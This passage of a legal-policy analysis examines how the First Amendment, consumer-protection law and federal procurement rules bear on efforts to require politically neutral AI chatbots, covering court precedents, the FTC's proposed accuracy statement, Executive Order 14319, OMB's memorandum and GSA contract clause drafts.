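Supporters of neutrality laws also have precedents. The best known is the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) fairness doctrine, which required radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and give opposing sides a fair hearing. A related rule gave people a right to reply to personal attacks. In 1964 a radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast an attack on the journalist Fred Cook, and the FCC ordered it to give him free airtime. The Supreme Court upheld the order and the doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969).

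The Court reasoned that frequencies were too scarce for everyone who wanted to broadcast, so the government had to license a few stations and could require them to share their airtime. The FCC dropped the doctrine in 1987, after concluding that it discouraged stations from covering controversy, though some European countries still require broadcasters to be impartial. *Red Lion* remains good law, but the Court has refused to extend it to cable television or the internet.

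In *Tornillo*, the Supreme Court rejected an argument based on economic scarcity, even though many American cities had a single newspaper. The scarcity argument for AI is the same, since it rests on the fact that only a handful of companies can afford to train the strongest models. Nobody needs a government licence to run a chatbot, and anyone can download an open model and adapt it. The fairness doctrine was also milder than Sample A, which judges each answer separately. A station had to be fair only across its programming as a whole, so it could broadcast a one-sided programme on Monday and the other side on Thursday.

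*Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* offers a stronger precedent, but for laws that promote competition or consumer choice rather than neutrality. Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations. In 1994 the Supreme Court agreed that this interfered with the companies' editorial discretion, but in 1997 it upheld the rule. Cable operators controlled the cable connection into the home, and Congress wanted to keep local stations alive for households without cable, regardless of what the stations said. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class of Online Platform Company Activities as Protected Expression* emphasises that promoting competition or consumer choice could still justify regulating platforms after *Moody*. By that reasoning, a state might require phone makers to let users replace the built-in chatbot with a rival. Users who disliked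 one model's politics could then switch without officials having to judge any model's answers.

*PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980) provides less support for neutrality mandates. The Court held that California could require a shopping mall owner to let students gather signatures there for a political petition. But the owner was not expressing anything through the mall and had not objected to the students' message. The Court reasoned similarly in *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), when it upheld a law requiring law schools to admit military recruiters. The schools could still teach whatever they liked about the military. A neutrality mandate applies to an AI model's answers, which are more like a school's lectures than its hosting of recruiters.

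The remaining argument is common carriage, the old rule that businesses such as railways and telephone companies must serve everyone. Texas has relied on it since 2021, and Thomas urged the lower courts to keep considering it. NetChoice and CCIA say that *Moody* emphatically rejected the state's arguments. That slightly overstates the ruling, since the majority never discussed common carriers by name, but its conclusion that feeds are expressive makes the theory hard to defend, at least for those feeds.

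A more basic problem with applying common carriage to chatbots is that they produce new words, while a telephone company carries a caller's words without changing them. Common carriage would better support a law that stopped AI companies from refusing customers because of their political party. Such a law would give Republicans and Democrats the same right to use a chatbot, but not a right to answers they agree with.

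### Whether a chatbot is less like a newspaper than a feed is

A regulator could accept *Moody* and still deny that it covers chatbots. Newspaper editors read what they print, and Facebook's staff write rules about which posts to remove, even though they do not read every post. An LLM developer has no stock of articles or posts to choose from, and nobody at the company sees an answer before the user does. Two users can also get different replies to the same question. On this view, a chatbot is less like the newspaper in *Tornillo* than a feed is, and a court should not extend the analogy again.

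Jackson's opinion in *Moody* gives this argument some support. She warned that courts must examine how the regulated activity works and not rely on a rough resemblance to an older medium. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), by the think tank TechFreedom, is more dismissive, calling the alarm over chatbots the latest in a long line of panics over new communications technologies. That history may be accurate, but it does not answer the argument about who selected what.

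A better answer is that the comparison with a feed also understates the developer's connection to what its chatbot says. A feed arranges other people's words, and the platform can disown any of them. A chatbot's answer comes from the company's own product, and people hold the company responsible for it, as they did with Google over Gemini. Developers also write far more detailed instructions about how to discuss politics than a feed's ranking system needs. Still, a developer has less control over each sentence than an editor does.

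Courts will probably have to look at the particular rule. If a law forbids an instruction in a system prompt, it regulates a sentence that somebody wrote, and *Tornillo* readily applies. If it penalises an opinion that the model learned from web text, the state can argue that it has not overridden anyone's editorial judgment. Even then, the state has to justify suppressing the opinion, and under *Moody* it cannot do so by claiming an interest in ideological balance.

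### Attempts to legislate neutral AI

Texas considered a neutrality rule for AI while it was still defending HB 20. Representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in March 2025. An early version would have prohibited AI systems that intentionally discriminated by political viewpoint. It would also have prohibited online services from using AI to block, demote or otherwise penalise users for their political speech. This second provision largely repeated HB 20 but applied only to automated moderation.

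Texas legislators removed the viewpoint language before Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill in June 2025. The Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, instead forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the "sole intent" of impairing rights that the US Constitution guarantees. This does little about political slant. The First Amendment restrains government, so a private chatbot that praises one party does not impair any user's constitutional rights. The state would also have to prove that the developer had no other purpose, such as making a product people would pay for.

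In March 2026, U.S. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft of a wide-ranging AI bill. The bill would require independent audits of high-risk AI systems for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation. Senators release discussion drafts to get comments before formally introducing a bill, and the drafts have no legal force.

The wording of Blackburn's draft can cover two different problems. One is discrimination in lending, as when an AI system that screens loan applications rejects people because they are registered Republicans. A ban on this would be much like other civil-rights laws, and requiring audits for it is fairly safe legally. The other is bias in expressed opinions, as when a chatbot describes Republican tax policy unfavourably. An audit for this makes a company measure its own speech against somebody else's idea of balance,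 though it is still less severe than a fine because the draft's audit duty does not by itself dictate what the chatbot says.

### Sample A under the First Amendment

Sample A, which imposes a fine for each chatbot answer that treats a party "less favourably", goes further than either proposal. If the answers are speech, as Mark and Scher expect courts to hold at least where people use a model to create them, the state is regulating speech rather than buying it or speaking for itself.

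Like almost any neutrality mandate, Sample A is content-based, so courts would normally apply strict scrutiny. The state will reply that the rule protects all parties equally, but HB 20 also nominally protected all viewpoints equally, and that did not help Texas defend it.

Requiring equal treatment also has odd results. The rule is not limited to the two main parties, so a company would owe $10,000 if its chatbot described a neo-Nazi party as worse than its rivals. It might also owe $10,000 if the chatbot accurately reported a fraud conviction on one side and none on the other. If the law's sponsors had also promised to eliminate "woke" chatbots, a judge could cite their statements as evidence against the law, as Hinkle did in Florida.

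The state then needs a compelling interest. Under *Moody*, political balance does not qualify. Protecting elections is more promising, and courts take it seriously, but the Supreme Court has not let states protect voters from one-sided advice. In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), it overturned the prosecution of a newspaper editor for an election-day editorial urging people to vote a particular way. A state can target false information about when or how to vote, and a law limited to that would be much safer and would not need to mention parties.

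Preventing deception is also a legitimate aim, at least where a company advertises its chatbot as neutral. But Sample A also fines companies that make no such claim, even one that openly sells a socialist chatbot to socialists. It also fines a company when its chatbot writes a campaign speech that a user asked for. A state worried about deception could enforce its ordinary law against false advertising, and a state worried about the power of a few companies could make it easier for users to switch chatbots. Because these milder options exist, the law would fail strict scrutiny, and very probably intermediate scrutiny as well.

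A court could also strike down Sample A for vagueness. Hinkle thought Florida's demand for "consistent" moderation was probably too vague, at least for some platforms, because people often disagree about what is consistent and the penalties were severe. He was equally critical of the ban on ranking candidates' posts. Read literally, it forbids placing them above or below other posts, which is unavoidable in a feed. Sample A's phrase "less favourably" is no clearer than "consistent", and developers cannot even comply by consistently applying a standard of their own.

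A developer could add a claim under Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for other people's content, as the plaintiffs did in both NetChoice cases. The claim is weaker for a chatbot, because its answers are not simply other people's content.

The state's best chance is to persuade the court that no person chose the offending answer. That would be difficult against a company with published rules on political even-handedness. It might work against a small operator that put an unmodified open model online without thinking about politics, though the operator could still rely on its users' right to receive the answers.

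Sample A is easier to challenge on its face than HB 20 was. It applies only when an answer treats parties unequally, so the state can't defend it by pointing to a large group of harmless applications like Venmo payments. A few might remain, such as a chatbot that a state agency runs in its own name. Even so, a developer would be wise to challenge the law first as applied to its own chatbot, and only then on its face. Hinkle remarked that a single platform might well have won without a trial if it had challenged only Florida's two most doubtful provisions, and only for vagueness. The trade associations had asked for much more and were by then in their sixth year of litigation.

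## Disclosure duties and consumer-protection claims about bias

A state that decides against punishing politically slanted answers can still try to expose them. It could require developers to publish their models' results on tests of political bias, as Sample B does, or it could sue a company that claims its chatbot is neutral when it takes sides. Both approaches rely on the law of advertising and product labels, where the First Amendment leaves governments more room to regulate than it does with newspapers or social media feeds.

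### What governments can make a business disclose

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. Ohio reprimanded him in part for not disclosing that they might still owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld that part of the reprimand. The Court reasoned that an advertiser has very little constitutional interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own terms, so Ohio's disclosure requirement only had to be reasonably related to preventing deception. The Court added that a disclosure duty could still be unlawful if it was unjustified or unduly burdensome.

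Several appeals courts have since applied this lenient test where nobody was being deceived, for example to country-of-origin labels on meat. A state defending Sample B needs courts to apply the test that broadly, because the law also covers developers who never claimed to be neutral.

The Supreme Court tightened the test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which concerned two California notices for pregnancy centres, many of them run by opponents of abortion. Licensed clinics had to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinic's and because abortion is a controversial topic. Unlicensed centres had to announce that they were unlicensed, and the Court rejected this notice too, even though it stated a plain fact about the centre. California had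 shown only a hypothetical problem, and a centre's billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to include a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages.

A required disclosure can be too burdensome even if it is true, and a state needs some evidence that people are being misled or are uninformed.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to AI. California had required large social media companies to report to its attorney general twice a year on whether their terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and on how they moderated posts in each. Elon Musk's X Corp. sued. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed. It concluded that the reports were not commercial speech, because a company that explains what it counts as hate speech is giving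 an opinion on a contested subject, even in its own words. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the provisions probably failed.

The court also suggested milder alternatives, such as requiring a company to say whether it moderates a category of content without defining that category, or to publish a sample of removed posts without explaining its criteria for removal.

### Whether a bias score is a fact

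Suppose a chatbot scores 62 out of 100 on a test of political bias. The score is a fact, but whether it measures bias depends on which questions somebody chose and what they counted as a neutral answer. Careful measurement can't settle which standard of neutrality is right. If the test asks whether human activity is warming the climate, a model that answers yes is neutral if the standard is the scientific evidence, but left-leaning if the standard is a midpoint between the American parties.

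Political bias has no agreed unit of measurement, which weakens the best argument for requiring AI developers to disclose it, the comparison with fuel-economy stickers. Carmakers must print a figure from a government test, and few people think this forces them to express an opinion, even though the test involves debatable choices about how people drive. That figure, however, is based on the gallon, which has an agreed meaning.

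Two decisions suggest how courts would treat the difference. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit stopped California from requiring a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. An international agency had classed the chemical as probably carcinogenic, but many regulators disagreed, and the court held that the state could not make sellers present one side of the dispute. In *Book People v. Wong* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, which had upheld HB 20, considered a Texas law that made booksellers rate the sexual content of books they sold to public schools. A state agency could overrule a rating, and a seller who would not adopt the agency's version could no longer sell to those schools. The court held that such ratings are neither factual nor uncontroversial, because raters must weigh many factors that depend on community standards.

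A political-bias score involves at least as much judgment. Counts are safer. For example, "The model declined 3 of 50 requests to argue for one party's policies and 9 of 50 for the other's" is a fact that readers can interpret, though choosing the requests also involves judgment.

### xAI's suit over training data

The Ninth Circuit is now considering how far *X Corp.* extends to AI developers. California's AB 2013 requires companies that offer generative AI in the state to publish summaries of their training data. xAI, Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued three days before the requirement took effect on January 1, 2026. The company argues that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels speech in violation of the First (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

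Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continues. He found xAI's trade-secret pleadings too general to show which secrets were at stake. xAI came closest to winning on its speech claim, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI’s bid to block California AI training data law*. The company argued that the law is subject to strict scrutiny because it is content-based, dictating the subject a company must write about. Bernal instead classed the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. In the passage that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, he reasoned that a disclosure can be commercial speech without being part of a sale, as long as it helps potential customers decide whether to use a particular company's model or rely on its output.

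In its appeal brief, California defends the law as serving "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. The state also has support from a free-speech organisation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* summarises a brief arguing that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal on November 18, 2026. Ten days later the court had not published a decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

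Bernal's ruling looks right on the law's actual contents. A company can say whether it used synthetic data, one of the items on California's list, with a yes or no and without expressing an opinion. *X Corp.* involved a different kind of question. But the ruling's reasoning about customers is broad enough that it could also cover a report on political bias, since people choosing a chatbot might want to know its politics and the ruling may treat a compelled statement as commercial if it is useful to customers. A loss for California would put Sample B in serious doubt in the western states, where most of the large American developers are based. Lawfare expects the level of scrutiny to decide many such cases and warns that drafting matters more than many policymakers assume.

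### Sample B in two versions

In the first version, developers publish the results of their own tests. The easiest form to defend covers only tests that a company has already run, and requires it to publish the score, questions and method. The company then reports results based on its own definition of bias. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish material of this kind, so the burden on them would be small. A court that treats the report as commercial speech would probably uphold the law.

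The drawback is that a company can avoid the duty by not testing. A legislature could close that gap by ordering every developer to test for political bias and publish the results, but this is legally riskier. A developer with no theory of political bias would have to invent one and publish it, and *X Corp.* protected a company from having to explain contested categories even in its own terms. The state could reduce the risk by borrowing the Ninth Circuit's idea of a sample. It could give developers a list of political prompts and require them to publish the answers, unrated, so that readers could judge for themselves. A small operator running somebody else's open model should probably be exempt, since the burden on each speaker matters under *NIFLA*.

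The second version, in which the developer must publish its score on the government's test, would probably fail. The developer would have to present a judgment it may think is wrong as information about its product, on a subject where Americans disagree sharply. *Book People* is very close to this, since it also involved an official rating that replaced the seller's own. Letting the company add a note of disagreement would help a little, but the company would still have to publish the state's message and then rebut it.

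Instead of requiring disclosure, the state can also run the test itself and publish the scores on its own website, as its own speech. In *NIFLA* the Supreme Court pointed out that California could have advertised its services itself without compelling the clinics to do so. That point is hard to rebut here, because testing a public chatbot requires little more than an account. Federal purchasers can ask their vendors for more disclosure under contracting rules.

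### When a slanted chatbot is a deceptive product

Deception law starts from what the company told its customers. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under a test the FTC adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The agency does not have to show that anyone was fooled, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes in its comments to the FTC. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, but states enforce similar laws, under which consumers can often sue too, and competitors can sue over false advertising under the federal Lanham Act.

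The First Amendment doesn't protect false commercial claims, so a company that advertises neutrality takes on a legal risk that companies making no such claim avoid. The size of that risk depends on the claim's wording. In December 2024 the FTC acted against IntelliVision, which had advertised facial-recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for this claim and that the software's error rates differed between groups. Testers can measure those error rates because each face match is either correct or incorrect.

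"Unbiased" is much vaguer when it describes politics, and courts treat vague boasts as puffery, which no reasonable buyer relies on. Prager University, a conservative video producer, sued Google after YouTube restricted some of its videos, claiming in part that YouTube had falsely presented itself as open to all views. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim because YouTube's statements about its commitment to free speech were opinions. A chatbot company that calls its model "fair" or "truth-seeking" could expect the same result.

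A regulator can check a specific promise without deciding what a balanced answer would be. If a company advertises, "We never instruct our chatbot to favour a party," while its system prompt tells the model to steer undecided voters towards one candidate, the regulator could prove the deception from the company's own files. Likewise, a company that advertises a 95% score on a test of even-handedness must have run the test and reported the result honestly. Even in these cases, the safest remedy is an order to stop making the claim, because an order to change the answers would bring back the problems of Sample A.

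If a company has made no express claim, the regulator must find an implied one. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by TechFreedom, points out that the FTC's 1983 policy requires the agency to establish an implied claim rather than assume one. Where the meaning is not evident from the company's words, the FTC needs outside evidence of how consumers understand them, such as a survey. Most users may well expect a chatbot to get the date of an election right, but it is much less clear that they expect it to have no detectable lean on gun control, or that they would agree on what that meant.

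### The December 2025 order and Colorado

The federal government has since tried to build a general rule on implied claims, starting with an objection to state AI laws. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to replace those laws with one national policy. It gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws requiring "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Because an executive order cannot itself override a state law, it can only direct agencies to look for statutes that do.

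The order named one state, Colorado. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and users of AI in areas such as lending, hiring and college admissions to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" and to make disclosures. xAI sued on April 9, 2026. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In its press release, the department said that laws like Colorado's force models "to produce false results or promote ideological bias".

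The Justice Department's complaint relied only on the Equal Protection Clause, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. It alleged that the Act in effect compelled companies to discriminate by race and sex, and xAI likewise objected to an exemption for systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Whatever the reason for leaving out the First Amendment, the choice was convenient, because the federal government would have had trouble policing the ideology of a model's outputs after arguing that they are protected speech.

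Both sides can still make speech arguments. A developer can argue that a duty to report on discrimination risks forces it to give opinions on a contested subject, as in *X Corp.* Colorado can reply that rejecting a loan applicant is conduct, whatever software made the decision, and that reports about how a lending tool works are ordinary product information. The state's position is fairly strong for a tool that ranks applicants but would be weaker for a chatbot that discusses affirmative action.

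No court has ruled on any of this. On the day the Justice Department joined the lawsuit, Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the Act temporarily, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico approved the agreement within hours (Cole, *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*). The state repealed the Act on May 14 and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as focusing more on the technology's results than on the technology itself. In early October, enforcement was still suspended and the lawsuit was continuing, while the attorney general prepared for a hearing on detailed rules later that month (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

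### The FTC's proposed statement

The FTC published its proposed policy statement in response to Trump's instruction on July 1, 2026, almost four months late. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) gives the fullest account. The FTC's premise is that AI companies have told the public, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to give users what they asked for, as accurately as the technology allows. It reasons that a company deceives its users if it secretly steers its model towards some other goal. The FTC's example is a developer that trains a model to distort answers to factual questions in order to correct what it sees as historical injustices. The FTC does not treat ordinary hallucinations, the false statements that models produce by mistake, as deception.

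A company can protect itself by disclosing what it is doing, but a line in the terms of service may not be enough. According to the passage of the statement reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the company must make clear that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". Obeying a state law does not excuse a failure to do so.

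The theory has some merit. People ask chatbots for medical and financial facts, often without checking the answers, and a company that deliberately falsified those facts for a political purpose would be hard to defend. But real cases can be less clear, as with Google's Gemini images, which resulted partly from steering and partly from a malfunction. Most political questions also have no correct answer for a model to suppress.

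Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the FTC identified no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) argues that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The FTC once held much the same view. In 2004 two advocacy groups asked it to act against Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced". FTC chairman Timothy Muris declined, saying that the agency could not assess the slogan without assessing the news, and that the First Amendment leaves that job to the public. Unlike Fox, many developers whom the new theory would cover have not advertised their balance.

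The FTC would probably reply, as Arnold & Porter expect, that it is policing misleading commercial statements, not editorial judgment. That argument works when a developer has made an express promise. When the promise is only implied, the disclosure that is supposed to cure the deception is itself compelled speech. A developer may sincerely believe that training its model to avoid stereotypes makes the answers more accurate. To be safe, it would still have to tell users that it had put some other goal ahead of what they wanted. That disclosure would express the FTC's opinion of the training, which is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

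The attempt to override state law is weaker still. Federal law displaces a state rule if a company cannot obey both, or if the state rule obstructs what Congress set out to do. The International Center for Law & Economics told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that prevents a company from also complying with the FTC Act. If disclosure cures the deception, as the FTC's own position holds, a company can comply with both laws by following Colorado's and prominently saying so. The FTC could still argue that state law obstructs Congress's aims, but Tech Policy Press finds that the agency barely makes this argument.

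The FTC's proposed policy statement is not binding. Comments closed on July 31, and the agency had apparently issued no final version by early December. Even a final version would only describe how the FTC interprets the law, and BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* calls a policy statement the least binding form of agency guidance. The FTC would still have to bring a case and persuade a judge. The subpoenas it sent to Anthropic and OpenAI in October concern safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Still, a company under investigation may change how its chatbot talks about politics before any judge rules.

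## What US federal purchasing rules require and on what authority

Unlike the FTC's draft statement, a contract term binds any vendor that signs it. Since the end of 2025, federal agencies have been adding political neutrality requirements to their AI contracts under a presidential order, a budget-office memorandum and clauses that individual agencies wrote. The wording changes from the order to the memorandum to the clauses, sometimes by only a few words, and a vendor must comply with the version in its contract.

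### The executive order

Executive Order 14319 directs agency heads to buy only LLMs "developed in accordance with" the two Unbiased AI Principles. One of these, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Few vendors would object to that goal, but none could guarantee meeting it, since every LLM makes some factual errors.

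The ideological-neutrality principle has two sentences that do not quite match. One requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". The other forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The exception for prompted judgments is sensible, and it protects the campaign speech that Sample A would punish.

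The exception for judgments that are "readily accessible" to the user is stranger. The order treats it as a duty to be transparent, which vendors can meet by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. So a developer could deliberately build in a slant, publish the instruction that produces it, and still comply with the sentence about developers. It is doubtful that the model would comply with the sentence about models, which has no exception.

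The order does not define "ideological dogmas" either. Its opening section describes what DEI means in AI. Part of that description concerns inaccuracy, such as suppressing facts about race or sex, but it also includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Read literally, that could cover a model that summarises research on unconscious bias for a personnel office. Vendors can argue that the opening section is a statement of purpose and creates no contractual duty, but officials have little other guidance on what the term means.

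Each contract must also make the vendor pay decommissioning costs if the agency terminates the contract for noncompliance after giving the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem. The order neither defines nor limits these costs. Agencies can already end almost any federal contract for their own convenience, as long as they pay for the work done so far, so they can drop a chatbot they dislike without a neutrality term. The term lets them find the vendor at fault and charge it for decommissioning.

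### The budget office's instructions

Agencies get their detailed instructions from *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-26-04. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal spending and purchasing for the president, issued it on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline.

OMB's memo restates both principles but omits "such as DEI" from the order's phrase "ideological dogmas such as DEI". A contract that copies the memo therefore names no ideology, which makes it easier to defend against a claim of viewpoint discrimination, even though a memo cannot amend an executive order and officials will know that Trump had DEI in mind.

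In practice the memo is mostly about paperwork. An agency seeking bids for an LLM must ask for at least four things:

- the developer's acceptable-use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the product;
- tutorials or other guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Agencies can ask vendors for more information if the planned use justifies it, and OMB suggests that public chatbots may justify it. They can ask about system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests, and any training done abroad. They can also ask about any change made to satisfy a government "other than the U.S. Federal Government", which includes Colorado as well as the European Union. The request for bias tests resembles Sample B, except that a company can avoid it by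 not bidding.

OMB set no passing score and did not explain how to recognise an ideological judgment. It mentioned only one method for political topics, which is testing pairs of prompts. It also acknowledged that neutrality matters less for some products, such as a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, where truth-seeking is likely to be more relevant.

OMB says agencies should identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract", to support termination when a vendor refuses to correct a violation. This label could also make it easier to hold a vendor liable under the False Claims Act, because materiality is an element of liability. Under the Act, a company that knowingly submits a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held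 that the government's label is relevant to materiality but does not settle it.

To establish liability under that Act, the government would have to prove that the company knew its claim for payment was false. A vendor that falsified its bias-test results would therefore be at serious risk, but one whose chatbot gave a one-sided answer about gun control probably would not. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) advises vendors to review new clauses carefully because of the risk of termination or other "legal exposure".

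The memo exempts national security systems, such as those used for intelligence and military command, but encourages agencies to apply it to them when practicable. It also does not cover AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration. An agency that obtains a model under a free open-source licence need not apply the requirements but should check the model before using it.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. Where practicable, they should also add the terms to existing contracts before using an option to extend them. The memo expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise. The order has no expiry date, so agencies would still have to buy neutral models after the memo expires, but would no longer have OMB's instructions for doing so.

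### Three versions of the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies across the government can order, so its standard terms affect far more vendors than one department's policy does. During 2026 GSA produced three versions of an AI clause, 552.239-7001, which also covers data protection, intellectual property and foreign suppliers.

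The March 6 version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the order. It prohibited all intentional "partisan or ideological judgments", including those a user asks for or can see, which makes it nearly the same as Sample C. It also restored the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion that OMB had dropped three months earlier. These requirements were softened somewhat because the vendor only had to make "commercial efforts" to comply. But a vendor and an agency could not negotiate changes to the paragraph on neutrality, as they could for those on data and intellectual property.

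A separate provision barred the AI system from refusing government requests based on the vendor's policies. This issue was also central to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. GSA removed a requirement to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes" from the June draft, a change EPIC (2026) welcomed.

The June draft applied only to LLMs rather than to AI generally, and it gave vendors more protection. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists a limit on decommissioning costs and a requirement for written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause. But the neutrality requirement became stricter for vendors. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the draft dropped the "commercial efforts" qualifier.

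GSA then issued the final text as a class deviation, an approved departure from its purchasing regulations that it can use before formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the main change was the removal of the ban on ideological judgments.

| | March draft | June draft | Final deviation, effective October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI systems generally | LLMs that process government data | Products in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
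| Factual answers | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthfulness | No "commercial efforts" qualifier | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Ideological judgments | Ban on intentional ones; DEI named as a dogma | Ban on embedding them | No ban |
| Government testing | At any time, with benchmarks that GSA may keep secret | Without notice; GSA must reveal benchmarks in some cases | Includes tests for "unsolicited ideological content" |
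| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | All reasonable costs | Up to a cap that the contracting officer sets | Up to 25% of the affected order |

### What vendors and civil-liberties groups objected to

Many vendors' main complaint was that they do not control the models they sell. A company that sells access to another company's model did not train it and often cannot inspect it. Contractors in this position argued that they generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality", in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Palantir, which builds software platforms around other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does, according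 to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

The June draft required contractors to pass its duties down the supply chain. The chip maker Nvidia said that the publisher of a free, downloadable model may have no relationship with the government and would never agree to those duties, so agencies could lose access to such models. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, also called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

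Others objected to the standard itself. BSA, a software industry group, considered the principles infeasible. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* noted that under the March draft, federal officials might treat testing for demographic bias as prohibited ideological content, even though state laws increasingly require companies to do such testing. EPIC, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), EFF and the civil-rights group Upturn jointly asked GSA to delete the "unbiased AI" requirements because nobody had properly defined them.

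The critics got much of what they wanted. The final clause applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data. The prime contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause but must use "best efforts" when vetting subcontractors. The rules on foreign control exempt fully open models, whose publishers release code and training data as well as weights, but not models with public weights and private training data. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah".

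The removal is incomplete. Vendors must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles", which the clause no longer lists. GSA also kept its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase it did not define. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, objected that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people". CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries thought even the remaining duty of objectivity left an official some room to pressure a vendor, though much less than before.

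"Unsolicited" implies that a partisan speech is acceptable if an official asked for one, so it restores part of the exception that GSA omitted in March. The testing right is still hard to explain, because with the ban gone, a vendor can fail the test without breaking any express promise to be neutral. The vendor could still lose the work, because the government may now suspend the model at any time.

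The order still directs every agency to include contract terms requiring compliance with both principles, but GSA's final clause covers only one of them in substance. Vendors may therefore still face a neutrality requirement, since an agency that orders through the Schedule may well add its own term.

### The Energy Department and the Pentagon

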